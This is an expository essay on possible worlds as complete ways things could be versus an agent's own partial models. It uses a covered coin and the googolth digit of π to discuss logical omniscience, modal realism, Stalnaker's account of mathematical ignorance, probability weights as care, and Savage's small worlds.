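# Possible worlds as an agent's own models

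## Worlds, models and what an agent does not know

A possible world is a complete way that things could be. Philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists use possible worlds to describe uncertainty. An agent, meaning anyone or anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, considers a range of worlds and does not know which is actual. The phrase "possible world" is at least as old as Leibniz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, it caught on among philosophers only in the 1960s, when logicians used it to explain "necessarily" and "possibly". There is still no agreement about what sort of thing a possible world is.

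Somebody tosses a coin and covers it with a cup after it lands, before anyone in the room sees which face is up. Nobody in the room knows whether the googolth digit of π after the decimal point is odd or even either, because nobody there has computed it (a googol is 10 to the power 100). Most people would probably bet on either question at even odds, and LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* gives 0.5 as the intuitive probability that the digit is odd. Somebody has to lift the cup and look to find out about the coin, but a long enough calculation would settle the digit without any looking. The people in the room already know everything that determines the digit but have not worked it out, which is called logical uncertainty.

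### Worlds, internal models and structures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on possible worlds starts with a woman sitting at her desk. The desk is in a house, the house is in a city, the city is on a planet, and the series presumably ends in one situation that includes everything, which is the actual world. If history had gone differently, there would still have been one all-inclusive situation, but a different one. Each of these all-inclusive situations is a possible world. In Saul Kripke's logic, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* describes it, a maximally consistent set of statements defines each world. Such a set contains no contradictions and includes either p or not-p for every statement p. So a world in which a coin shows heads also fixes the year stamped on the coin, the weather on Neptune and the googolth digit of π.

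Nobody carries a complete description of a world in their head. A person predicting a coin toss might have in mind only that there is a coin, that it has two faces, and that tossed coins land on each about equally often. An *internal model* is a partial description of this kind, which an agent uses to predict. It answers some questions and leaves others open. The agent's *credence* in a statement is the strength of its belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. In this example, the credence in heads is one half.

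Logicians use the word "model" differently, for a structure in which a given sentence is true. A *structure* is a set of objects with relations among them, plus labels that tie these to the symbols of a formal language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* explains that a structure makes each sentence of its language either true or false. For example, "for every number there is a greater one" is true in the structure whose objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, but false in the structure whose only objects are 1, 2 and 3, so only the first structure is a model of the sentence. Lloyd (1998), in *Models*, uses the word in the same way for whole theories, where a model is a structure that makes all the sentences of the theory true.

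The word "model" is awkward for anyone who reads across the two fields. An internal model is a description, which may or may not be accurate, whereas a logician's model is a thing that some description is true of. It is safer to call the logician's object a "structure" and keep "model" for the description. A structure is not a possible world either, because it settles the truth only of sentences in its own language, which may have a very small vocabulary, and its objects can be anything, including numbers.

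### Kinds of possibility

The statement that something travels faster than light is *logically* possible because it contains no contradiction, but *physically* impossible because the laws of nature forbid it. It is *epistemically* possible for an agent who cannot rule it out given what they know. Isaac Newton could not have ruled it out, but a physicist who knows special relativity can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* treats this dependence on a body of information as the distinguishing feature of epistemic possibility, which, unlike the other kinds, varies between people and over time.

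| Statement | Logically possible? | Physically possible? | Epistemically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something travels faster than light | Yes | No | For Newton, yes; for a modern physicist, no |
| The coin under the cup shows heads | Yes | Yes | Yes, until somebody lifts the cup |
| The googolth digit of π is odd | Only if it is in fact odd | Only if it is in fact odd | Yes, for anyone who has not computed it |

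The last row treats the truths of arithmetic like those of logic. This makes little difference, because the parity of the digit follows logically from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic and the definition of π, and we can suppose that the people in the room know both thoroughly.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a famous example similar to the digit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to show that an epistemic possibility can be a mathematical impossibility. For all we know, the conjecture may be true or may be false, yet one of the two could not have been the case. Nor is every logical possibility an epistemic one, since any living person can rule out the logical possibility that no human beings ever existed.

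Many philosophers add metaphysical possibility, which concerns how things could have been given their natures. Kripke argued that gold could not have had any atomic number but 79, although only empirical work could reveal this. If he was right, an inquirer who did not yet know gold's atomic number had to take seriously a world where it is 78, even though things could never have been that way. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson reply that there is a single space of worlds, which sentences describe in two ways. One description covers what is true if a given world turns out to be actual, and the other covers what would have been true if that world had been actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) doubts that this reply covers mathematics, because it works only where the two descriptions differ, and they do not seem to differ for mathematical sentences.

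The phrase "cannot rule out" can also be read more or less strictly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on modality, an agent can rule out whatever its evidence and *ideal* reasoning, free of cognitive limits, would exclude. On that strict reading, the parity of the digit was never open to anybody. If only what the agent has actually established counts, the parity is open to everyone in the room. A 1967 example of Ian Hacking's, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, favours the strict reading. The mate of a salvage ship works from an old log, makes mistakes in his calculations and announces that a wreck may be in a certain bay. A more careful look at the log would have placed it at least thirty miles further south. Hacking concludes that the mate said something false, though nobody at the time knew better. By that standard, someone who could calculate the fiftieth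 digit of π by hand but says only that it may be odd also speaks falsely, because the digit is 0. Nobody can make such a check for the googolth digit, and it is much less clear what Hacking's standard implies there.

### Knowledge as truth in every remaining world

Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) made a logic out of this picture. Rendsvig and Symons (2019), in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, quote his later statement of the guiding assumption: to attribute an attitude to a person is to divide the possible worlds into those in accordance with the attitude and those incompatible with it. For knowledge the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the now standard clause:

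*w* ⊨ K*ₐ*φ if and only if *w′* ⊨ φ for all *w′* such that *w* R*ₐ* *w′*

The left side means "in world *w*, agent *a* knows φ". R*ₐ* links *w* to every world *w′* that *a* cannot rule out when in *w*. So the agent knows φ exactly when φ is true in all of these worlds.

Suppose the coin under the cup shows heads, but the agent cannot tell whether it is in the heads-world or the tails-world. "Heads" is false in the tails-world, so the agent does not know that the coin shows heads. It does know that the coin shows heads or tails, because that is true in both worlds. It also knows that it does not know which, since its ignorance is the same in both. When somebody lifts the cup, the agent can rule out the tails-world. "Heads" is then true in every remaining world, so the agent knows that the coin shows heads.

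The same clause has a consequence that takes three lines to derive.

1. Suppose *a* knows φ. Then φ is true in every world that *a* cannot rule out.
2. Suppose φ entails ψ. Then ψ is true in every possible world where φ is true.
3. So ψ is true in every world that *a* cannot rule out, which is to say that *a* knows ψ.

A logical truth is true in every possible world, so every agent knows it, however long it is. An agent that knows all logical truths and all consequences of what it knows is *logically omniscient*. The derivation does not depend on which worlds R*ₐ* connects. Logicians have tried many restrictions on that relation. Some affect whether an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, but the agent is logically omniscient under all of them. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago 2006) lists seven closure conditions as part of the problem, of which closure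 under entailment is the strongest. Even one of the weaker conditions is odd: whoever knows φ also knows "φ or ψ", for any ψ.

In the case of the digit, the people in the room know the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of π. Together these either entail that the digit is odd or entail that it is even, so by line 3 the people know which. They cannot be undecided between a world where the digit is odd and a world where it is even, because those worlds are not both possible.

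A logician can avoid this on paper. In the formal language, a basic statement is a single letter with no internal structure, so "heads" and "odd" yield four combinations, and a structure with four points represents an agent who is ignorant of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic logic has a diagram like this for a hen and a dog in a yard, where all four points are ways the yard could be. With the coin and the digit, two of the four points have the wrong digit of π. These two are consistent as lists of letters, but no complete and coherent world matches them. Anyone who keeps them in the diagram is using impossible worlds, at which some logical or mathematical truth fails.

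The semantics requires only a consistent description of the alternative, which the coin has and the digit lacks. This difference remains even if the coin, given the air currents and the movements of the hand, could only have landed as it did. LessWrong grants that the coin was determined in this way, but notes that we can still imagine it having come up the other way, while a world with different mathematical facts is hard to imagine.

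Hintikka recognised the difficulty in 1962 and answered that the logic describes which claims a person can defend. Someone who knows φ and says he does not know its consequence ψ is in an indefensible position, because an argument he would accept could change his mind. Jago, building on objections by Roderick Chisholm and Max Hocutt, shows that this answer fails because some entailments involve sentences so long that no physical agent could parse them, so no argument would change anyone's mind. If the definition of indefensibility requires only that a proof exists, it becomes true but explains nothing, since it then amounts to saying that ψ follows from φ. Hintikka (1989) later called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken".

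The remaining defence is to treat the logic as an idealisation that describes what is implicit in an agent's knowledge, or what a reasoner without limits would know. Jago accepts that this does no harm in some applications, many of them in computer science. It does not help with the digit, because the digit's parity is implicit in what everybody in the room knows.

Hintikka's own possibilities were smaller than worlds. In 1962 he used "model sets", which are sets of sentences that never contain both a sentence and its negation. If a model set contains a conjunction, it also contains both halves, and if it contains a disjunction, it also contains at least one half. It may leave out most of what there is to say. In *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, a review of a book by Vincent Hendricks, Arló-Costa objects to the habit of replacing these partial descriptions with complete worlds, and repeats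 Hintikka's late complaint that calling the possibilities "possible worlds" is "a symptom of intellectual megalomania". Making the possibilities smaller does not remove omniscience. In Arló-Costa's reconstruction, each partial description stands for all the ordinary worlds that fit it, so logical truths hold at every one. He traces the problem mainly to the rule that an agent knows whatever is true in all the alternatives, however complete or incomplete each one is.

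### The same worlds with numbers on them

Probability theory begins with a *sample space*, usually written Ω, which is a set of outcomes of which exactly one occurs. An *event* is a set of outcomes. If the outcomes are possible worlds, each statement corresponds to an event, the set of worlds where the statement is true. A probability function P gives every event a number that is at least 0, gives Ω the number 1, and adds up over events that do not overlap. The agent's credence in a statement is then the probability of the corresponding event.

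For the coin, Ω contains a heads-world and a tails-world, each with probability 1/2. Lifting the cup rules out one of them, and the other then has probability 1.

The problem of logical omniscience also arises with probabilities. A logical truth is true in every world, so its event is Ω and its probability is 1. If φ entails ψ, the event for φ lies inside the event for ψ, so P(φ) cannot exceed P(ψ). In the digit example, the event "odd" is either all of Ω or empty, so its probability must be 1 or 0, although nearly everyone would say one half.

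The problem extends beyond number theory. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, and LessWrong points out that an agent must know what the hypothesis implies to have this number. An astronomer who has a theory of gravity but has not finished computing the orbit does not yet know how well the night's observation agrees with the theory.

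The axioms of probability allow a sample space with two outcomes, "odd" and "even", each with probability 1/2. They do not restrict what the outcomes can be, just as formal semantics allows any non-empty set to serve as the set of "worlds". The difficulty appears once the agent also has credences in the axioms of arithmetic. It gives those axioms credence 1, and they entail one of the two parities, so the rule for entailment requires that parity to have credence 1 as well, but the agent gives it only 1/2.

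That leaves two questions. The first is whether possible worlds exist independently of anyone who reasons about them, as modal realists believe, or are partial models that an agent builds and assigns probabilities to. The second is how to handle the case of the digit, where even odds seem reasonable although one of the two answers is true in no possible world.

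## Worlds that do not depend on any agent

The Earth has one moon but could have had two. Presumably that was already true three billion years ago, when nobody existed who could think about moons. If possibilities exist only in agents' minds, it is hard to see what made it true then. This is the simplest reason to think that possible worlds exist whether or not anyone thinks about them.

Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, gives another reason, based on Goldbach's conjecture. He assumes, in line with classical mathematics, that the conjecture is either true or false. If it is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. A direct computation would show this, and its result could not have been different. If the conjecture is true, computation would show that each of the numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on is the sum of two primes, so none of them could be an exception in another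 world. The conjecture is therefore either true in every world or false in every world, even if no proof exists. An agent's failure to rule out an exception does not make a world with one possible.

Philosophers who accept all this still disagree about what sort of thing a world is.

### Other universes

In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, David Lewis (1986) holds that other possible worlds are universes as concrete as ours, a view called *modal realism*. deRosset (2011), in *David Lewis On the Plurality of Worlds*, describes them as "things of the same kind" as our universe. On this view, the worlds are not related to one another in space or time, and nothing in one causes anything in another, so we could not travel to another world or observe one. Every way a world could be is a way that some world is, so there is a universe where a planet very like the Earth has two moons.

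On this view, "actual" works like "here". When we call our universe actual, we only mean that we are in it, and people in the universe with two moons are equally right to call theirs actual. The philosopher Butterfield, in *The Multiverse*, compares worlds with places. Somebody in Westminster Abbey may find it especially real, but will readily agree that the Sydney Opera House is just as real and merely far away.

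Modal realism also treats uncertainty about the coin under the cup as uncertainty about which universe the agent is in. In some universes, somebody is looking at a cup that covers a coin like this one showing heads, and in others the coin shows tails. The agent could know everything about which universes exist and still not know which one it is in. According to Lewis, nobody lives in two universes, but other universes contain our *counterparts*, who resemble us closely. "You might have bet on tails" is true because one of your counterparts did.

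Lewis's first argument for his worlds was from ordinary language, and Fisher (2024), in *David Lewis on Ways Things Might Be*, traces it to Lewis's earlier book *Counterfactuals*. Lewis argued that everybody believes things could have been different in countless ways, so there are many ways things could have been, and he proposed to call these ways possible worlds. Robert Stalnaker pointed out the flaw in 1976. As Bricker (2014) explains, a "way things could have been" seems to be abstract, perhaps a property that nothing has, rather than a concrete universe. Similarly, a way of arranging furniture is not a roomful of furniture.

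By 1986 Lewis had given up on this argument and defended worlds on the ground that they are useful. Philosophers rely on many notions that they find hard to explain, and anyone who accepts worlds can define a good number of them:

- It is possible that φ if and only if φ is true at some world, and necessary that φ if and only if φ is true at every world. deRosset (2023) names the equivalence for possibility after Leibniz.
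- "If I had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in those worlds, among the ones where I drop it, that are most like ours.
- The content of a belief is the set of worlds where the belief is true.
- A property is the set of all the things that have it, in any world. Our world contains no unicorns and no dragons, so a definition confined to our world would make being a unicorn and being a dragon the same property.

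Mathematicians accept sets for a similar reason, since they can define numbers, functions and shapes using only set membership. In Bricker's account, Lewis offers worlds as a "paradise for philosophers", as sets are said to be for mathematicians. He thinks that if usefulness is a good reason to believe in sets, it is also a good reason to believe in worlds.

Lewis needs the worlds to be concrete because he wants to explain possibility without presupposing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* presents this as one of the first aims of his book. We can say what a universe is without using the word "possible". That is much harder for a consistent description of a universe, because a description is ordinarily called consistent if everything in it could be true together.

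The obvious objection is that we could never know about universes that have no effect on us. Lewis answers that we know about numbers, which have no effect on us either. Another objection is that modal realism leaves no reason to do good. If I save a drowning child here, a counterpart of mine in another universe still lets a counterpart of the child drown, and the total suffering across all worlds is the same whatever I do. Lewis replies that we care about what we ourselves do and what happens to the people around us, and that we never cared about the total.

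Many philosophers have no particular objection to modal realism and just find it incredible, a reaction that Lewis called "the incredulous stare". Butterfield considers the view coherent but cannot believe it, and in a draft of *The Multiverse* (2022) he reports that almost no philosopher believes it. He adds that Lewis never claimed to have an irrefutable argument, and agreed that most of the benefits are available to people with a more cautious view of what worlds are. That concession considerably weakens the argument from usefulness. The remaining benefit is the promise of a definition of possibility in other terms, and a philosopher who is content to leave possibility undefined has little reason to accept infinitely many universes for it.

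### Worlds as abstract objects

On the cautious views, worlds are abstract, as numbers are. One of these views holds that a world is the maximal consistent set of sentences that describes it. Exactly one such set contains only truths, and calling a world actual means that it is this set. Nobody has to write the sentences down, and if abstract objects exist at all, these sets existed before there were any agents.

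The difficulty lies in the word "consistent". If it means that the sentences could all be true together, the definition of a possible world is circular, because it uses the notion of possibility. It could instead mean that no contradiction follows from the sentences by the rules of logic. That avoids the circularity but admits sets of sentences that describe no possible world. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but the usual axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove it. Then the axioms do not contradict the claim that the conjecture has an exception, and some maximal consistent set contains both the axioms and that claim. By Kripke's argument, there is no possible world in which the conjecture has an exception. The parity of the googolth digit of π does not cause this problem, because the axioms settle it.

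On Stalnaker's view, a world is a way things might have been, which is a property that the whole universe could have. The actual world is the one that the universe does have. Lewis asked how an abstract object with no parts could represent two moons rather than one, and he called theories that leave this unexplained "magical". Defenders of these theories can answer that every theory has to leave something unexplained.

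Kripke thinks much of the puzzlement about possible worlds comes from the word "world", and suggests "possible state (or history) of the world" as a better phrase. He illustrates this with a school exercise. Two dice, A and B, can land in 36 ways. If all are equally likely, the probability of a total of eleven is 2/36, or 1/18, because two states give that total: A shows 5 and B shows 6, or the other way round. The 36 states are little possible worlds in which we ignore everything except the dice. Only one is realised when the dice fall, and no pupil supposes that there are 35 further pairs of dice somewhere. For Kripke, a sample space in probability theory is just a space of possible worlds in this sense.

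He uses the same example to explain that we stipulate possible worlds rather than discover them. A pupil might ask how we can tell which die is A in the state where A shows 6 and B shows 5. That pupil would have misunderstood the exercise, because we specified the state as one where A shows 6. If we had specified only the numbers, and not which die shows each, there would have been 21 states instead of 36. Likewise, we can talk about a situation in which Richard Nixon lost the election of 1968 without inspecting the people in some distant universe to work out which of them is Nixon, because we stipulated that the situation is about him.

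When we stipulate a world, we choose which possibility to talk about, but not what is possible. Somebody who stipulates that Nixon lost describes a way things could have gone. If the googolth digit of π is odd, somebody who stipulates that it is even describes no possible world. The same limit applies to the small worlds Kripke also allows, which include only what matters for the problem at hand. Each of the 36 states of the dice is part of some complete way the world could have been, but this is true of only one of the digit's two states, "odd" and "even".

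People can use modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", without taking a view on any of this. The philosopher C. I. Lewis (no relation to David Lewis) wrote down formal systems of it from about 1915, decades before possible worlds became the standard way to interpret them. According to Kripke, possible worlds first appealed to logicians because they let them study modal logic with the set-theoretic methods that had already worked for ordinary logic, and those methods work whatever the worlds are. Kripke also denies that worlds explain what possibility is, because someone who lacks the idea of possibility is unlikely to understand what a possible world is.

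### Branches of the quantum state

Physicists use the term "many worlds" in a different sense. In quantum theory, the state of a system can be a sum of parts that differ in, for example, where an object is. Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a box with a device that kills it if a certain atom decays. The equations lead to a state in which the cat is alive in one part and dead in another, although anyone who opens the box finds it either alive or dead. Hugh Everett proposed that both parts remain, so both cats exist, each in its own branch. On this view, a process called decoherence prevents an observer in one branch from seeing the cat in the other.

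Butterfield describes these branches as "physically real, i.e. actual". They belong to one physical reality with one set of laws, and the two cats share a past, whereas Lewis's worlds share nothing. Lewis's worlds are also far more numerous, since they include universes with different laws and universes in which quantum theory is false. Physicists who believe in Everett's branches think the branches make the best sense of a theory with a great deal of experimental support, while Lewis argued from the needs of philosophy. Somebody could consistently accept either the branches or modal realism and reject the other. Alastair Wilson has proposed merging the two, so that the branches are the possible worlds. Butterfield sees advantages in this but does not endorse it.

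If the coin in the room were a quantum device, then according to Everett's theory it would come up heads in some branches and tails in others. The digit of π would be the same in every branch, although a computer might malfunction in some branch and print the wrong answer.

### Stalnaker on ignorance of mathematics

If worlds are independent of agents and no mathematical falsehood holds in any of them, we need an explanation of what a person ignorant of mathematics does not know. Stalnaker made the most determined attempt to give one, notably in *Inquiry* (1984). He takes a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses or a person believes, to be a set of possible worlds.

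Suppose "the googolth digit of π is odd" is true. Then it is true in every world, and so is "2 + 2 = 4". Both sentences pick out the set of all worlds, so they express the same proposition. All mathematical truths express this proposition, which is the only necessary one. Everybody believes it, just as every agent in Hintikka's logic knows all logical truths.

So the people in the room cannot be ignorant of the proposition. Stalnaker suggests that they do not know whether the sentence "the googolth digit of π is odd" expresses the necessary proposition or the impossible one, which is true in no world. Which one it expresses is contingent, because words could have had other meanings. In some worlds, for example, people use "odd" to mean even. The people in the room can therefore divide their credence between worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false, though π has its correct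 digits in all of them.

But the people in the room speak English, so they know what "π", "digit" and "odd" mean and how to put the words together. The sentence expresses the necessary proposition in every world where the words have those meanings. Their knowledge of English therefore already excludes the worlds where the sentence is false, and they are omniscient again. Hartry Field raised this difficulty.

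Stalnaker answers that people do not hold all their beliefs together. Lewis gave an example from his own life. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No world fits all three beliefs, but he relied on different ones at different times without noticing the conflict. In Stalnaker's account, a person can have several separate bodies of belief, each with its own set of open worlds, and reasoning consists largely of combining them. In the case of the digit, what somebody knows about the meaning of "π" and what they know about each step of the calculation would belong to different bodies of belief. Each on its own leaves open whether the sentence is true, and the calculation combines them.

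This is believable for Nassau Street, where two or three bodies of belief are enough. But calculating the googolth digit takes a vast number of steps, and a person who knows the few rules it uses does not seem to have a mind divided into that many pieces.

The idea that the ignorance concerns a sentence also faces an objection. An English speaker and a Japanese speaker who each work out the fiftieth digit of π seem to learn the same thing, that it is 0. In Stalnaker's account, they learn about different sentences in different languages. But both would say they had been unsure about a number, not about language. The digit example favors Stalnaker in one respect, because which digit stands in which place depends on our writing numbers in base ten. Goldbach's conjecture does not depend on any notation, and a mathematician who has worked on it for thirty years knows perfectly well what it means.

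Stalnaker's supporters could look for the uncertainty in the physical world instead. Kripke observes that people sometimes believe a number is prime because of a computer's output, and that their evidence is then about the machine and the laws of physics. Two people who bet on the googolth digit could likewise be betting on what a computer would print. It prints "odd" in some possible worlds and "even" in others. But if they also know that the computer works correctly, only one of these outcomes is possible, so these worlds don't capture their uncertainty either.

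### Weights as a measure of care

Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, combined real worlds with a more radical view of the numbers an agent assigns to them. The idea comes from agent foundations, which studies how an ideal agent, human or artificial, would reason and choose. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), posted on the forum LessWrong, Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and considers four answers to the question of what the weights mean.

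| Which worlds are real? | What does a world's weight measure? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief that this world is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real |
| All | Belief that one is in this world | Nothing favours any world at the start, but the weights cannot all be equal |
| All, to different degrees | How real the world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
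| All | How much the agent cares about the world | This seems arbitrary too, but perhaps values are allowed to be |

An agent's *prior* is the set of weights it has before it observes anything. Dai argues that a prior should represent total ignorance but never does. One popular prior treats the world as the output of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and gives more weight to worlds that a short program can produce. But there are many such machines, and a program that is short on one may be long on another, so choosing a machine already puts information into the prior. Dai leans towards the last answer in the table because it leaves the most room for arbitrary choices.

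It may seem strange that a probability could measure care. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the action *a* for which this sum is highest:

Σ*_w* P(*w*) · U(*a*, *w*)

Here P(*w*) is the weight of world *w*, and U(*a*, *w*) is how good things are in *w* if the agent does *a*. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.3 on worlds where it rains today. Getting soaked would lower U by 10, and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 2. Going without the umbrella lowers U by 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, which is more than 2, so the agent takes the umbrella. The calculation uses only the product of P and U, so the result is the same whether 0.3 is how strongly the agent expects rain or how much it cares about the worlds where it rains, compared with the others. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, describes the choice in the second way, as helping the versions of yourself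 who will be rained on and inconveniencing the rest.

In the comments on Dai's post, a reader objected that if no fact decides how much weight a world deserves, wishful thinking becomes reasonable, because you could put all the weight on worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people do not care only about those worlds. Dai doubts that you would put all your money into lottery tickets if you were given a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real, and if you would not, you presumably already care more about worlds with simple laws. The reader was partly persuaded but still thought there was a question about what he would actually experience. He had tried wishing for things when he was younger, and they had not happened.

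The reply explains why an agent with ordinary concerns would behave sensibly, but it does not show that an agent with different concerns would be making a mistake. Matolcsi's test case is somebody who assigns a 50% probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room. Matolcsi feels that this must be wrong in some important sense, and not a matter of taste like preferring chocolate to vanilla. If weights only measure care, it is hard to say what the error is, as long as the person cares enough about worlds where Bigfoot was in none of the earlier rooms but is in this one.

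Matolcsi nevertheless ends up with a version of the care view. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), from the same series, rejects both an objective degree of reality and the proposal to care about worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their laws. One could equally rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. Matolcsi puts only about 0.1% of all care on simplicity. Evidence then largely determines which worlds matter to a decision. In the most dramatic worlds there would probably be dragons, and we see none, so our actions probably have little effect on those worlds. Worlds favoured for reasons other than simplicity account for only about 1% of what is at stake in a decision, by an estimate that Matolcsi admits is made up. On this view, an agent learns from an observation where its actions make a difference,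 not that the other worlds are unreal.

The physicist Max Tegmark has an even larger collection of worlds in mind than Lewis did. He claims that our universe is a mathematical structure and, as Aaronson puts it in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*, that every such structure "exists" in the same sense as ours. Critics reply that if physical existence is the same as mathematical existence, the claim means only that mathematical objects are mathematical objects.

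The dispute over the weights continues. *PSA* (2026), another LessWrong post, lists Tegmark among those who want an objective prior and counts Dai, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant on the side of care. It calls care "a bit unmotivated", because what is probable should not depend entirely on what anyone prefers. It suggests that one might drop the weights and add up what happens across all the worlds, using numbers for which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. A commenter objected that counting cannot replace probability even for a biased coin, which has two outcomes with unequal chances. The author replied that one could integrate instead of counting, but had no new account of what the probabilities of a quantum coin are.

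None of these proposals yields the probability of one half that the people in the room give to the digit being odd. An agent can care equally about the worlds where the coin shows heads and the worlds where it shows tails because both kinds exist, but there are no worlds where the digit has the wrong parity, since π is the same in every mathematical structure. An early comment on Dai's post made a similar point, that many things seem possible to us only because we are not logically omniscient. Someone who reads weights as care can keep ordinary probabilities for mathematical questions, but then the one half for "odd" is a degree of belief, and it still has to be defined over possibilities of some kind.

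## Worlds as models the agent builds

Many people who use probabilities believe in only one world. When they talk about possible worlds, they mean descriptions in somebody's head, such as "the coin shows heads". They think nothing has to exist that fits the wrong descriptions. If they are right, a person can give credence one half to an unknown digit of π being odd even if there is no world where π is different. The person only needs to have two descriptions and not yet have worked out which is correct.

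Shminux (2018) defends this view in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post on LessWrong. He argues that physics does not let agents change the world merely by deciding to, and that what feels like making a decision is really learning which possible world is actual. He compares a person to a passenger in an invisible car, who constantly sees new landscapes and keeps correcting a map of what lies ahead. In the comments, he writes that a possible world "is about the observer's mental model". He also denies that there are real counterfactuals, meaning facts about how things would have gone otherwise, and says there are only models in an observer's mind, some of which match observations better than others.

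Shminux's possible worlds are internal models, since nobody's mental model settles every question. A cancer insurer can feed a customer's medical records into a statistical model and set a price from the result, such as a 52% chance of cancer in the next twenty years. The model is far simpler than even a small part of the customer's body. The insurer can also get a useful estimate of her risk if she stops smoking, without building a universe where she does. Some people who hold this view conclude that there are only real models and logical descriptions of models.

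### A modest claim and a strong one

The modest claim is that the worlds people use in reasoning are representations. Reality still exists, and a representation may or may not fit it. Writers on LessWrong often call the representation the map and the reality the territory. *Mind projection*, a page there about confusing the two, compares the mistake to thinking you can fold up the territory and put it in your pocket.

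*A philosophical kernel* (2025), a later post that cites shminux's, accepts the modest claim and works out some of the details. It treats models as mathematical tools for describing the one universe and denies that they describe any other realm. The post advises answering the question of what would have happened if the universe had started in a different state by taking the laws that hold throughout our universe, putting in the other starting state, and working out what follows. This is a mathematical exercise, and its answer doesn't require a second universe to exist.

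Shminux goes further. He dislikes the word "exist" when it refers to an objective reality, and says that for him it is "models all the way down". He recommends replacing "true" with "useful" and "exist" with "usefully modeled as". For example, it is useful to model a car as a car, and an electron going through a double slit as a brief spike in a quantum field. He thinks there is no further question about which of these is really there.

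Many commenters objected to the strong claim. Shminux had described choice as a feeling produced by a process in the brain, and had called any further claim about it a projection of the mind. A commenter pointed out that this is itself a claim about reality, because something is only a projection if nothing outside the mind corresponds to it, and its presence in a model does not show that. The commenter seems to be right, since drawing a river on a map is no evidence that the river doesn't exist. The post also mentions a single actual world that we observe in the end, which is hard to describe without referring to something beyond the models. Uncertainty about the coin or the digit requires only the modest claim, whether or not usefulness could ever replace truth.

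### Probability as partial information

The best-known LessWrong statement of the modest claim is about probabilities. In *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines that somebody hands you a coin and tells you it is biased, but not which way or by how much. You toss it and cover it with your hand. A frequentist, who defines probability as how often something happens in the long run, won't give heads a probability of 0.5, because that is the one value a biased coin cannot have. Yudkowsky sides with the Bayesian, who gives 0.5. The coin has already landed, so the number can only describe what you know about it.

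Yudkowsky took the idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes argues in *Probability Theory as Logic* that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to any physical tendency.

A card puzzle in Yudkowsky's post shows how the inferences work. Suppose I hold two cards from a four-card pack containing the aces and twos of hearts and spades. The six possible hands are equally likely. If you ask whether I have at least one ace and I say yes, you can rule out the pair of twos. Five hands remain and one of them is the pair of aces, so its probability is 1/5. If you ask instead whether I have the ace of spades and I say yes, only three hands remain, and the probability of two aces is 1/3. The probabilities differ, even though I may hold the same cards in both cases, because the two answers rule out different hands.

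This is good evidence that the probability is not a property of the cards, but weaker evidence that the possibilities themselves are in the agent's mind. David Lewis could have accepted every step of the argument and still held that each of the six hands exists in some universe.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether a fair die doesn't have a 1/6 chance of landing on each face, regardless of what anyone knows. Another answered with a picture from Jaynes, in which each point in a space represents one way a coin could leave your fingers, with a particular position, speed and spin. A point is black if the coin will land heads and white if it will land tails. The colors form an extremely fine pattern, and ordinary measurements only narrow the toss to a region that looks gray. The shade of gray is your probability of heads. With precise enough measurements, you would know the color of the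 exact point, and the probability would be 1 or 0.

The first reader still has a point, because the pattern depends on the coin. If a weighted coin lands heads in 80% of ordinary tosses, that is a fact about its shape and how people toss it, and it was true before anyone suspected it. Another commenter brought up quantum indeterminacy and noted that probability based on ignorance does not rule out another kind. The modest claim can allow for both, since the credences in an agent's head may include credences about real tendencies.

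### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage made partial descriptions the basis of decision theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972). His theory has states of the world, consequences and acts, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. *On rereading Savage* (2021) treats a state as a description sufficient to compute the consequences of each act. For someone betting on a horse race, each state only has to name the winning horse, because the winner determines what every bet pays.

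In Savage's example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
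| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage's two states leave out almost everything, including the color of the bowl and the cook's choice. Shminux's worlds include the choice, so he would list six worlds here, one for each cell of the table.

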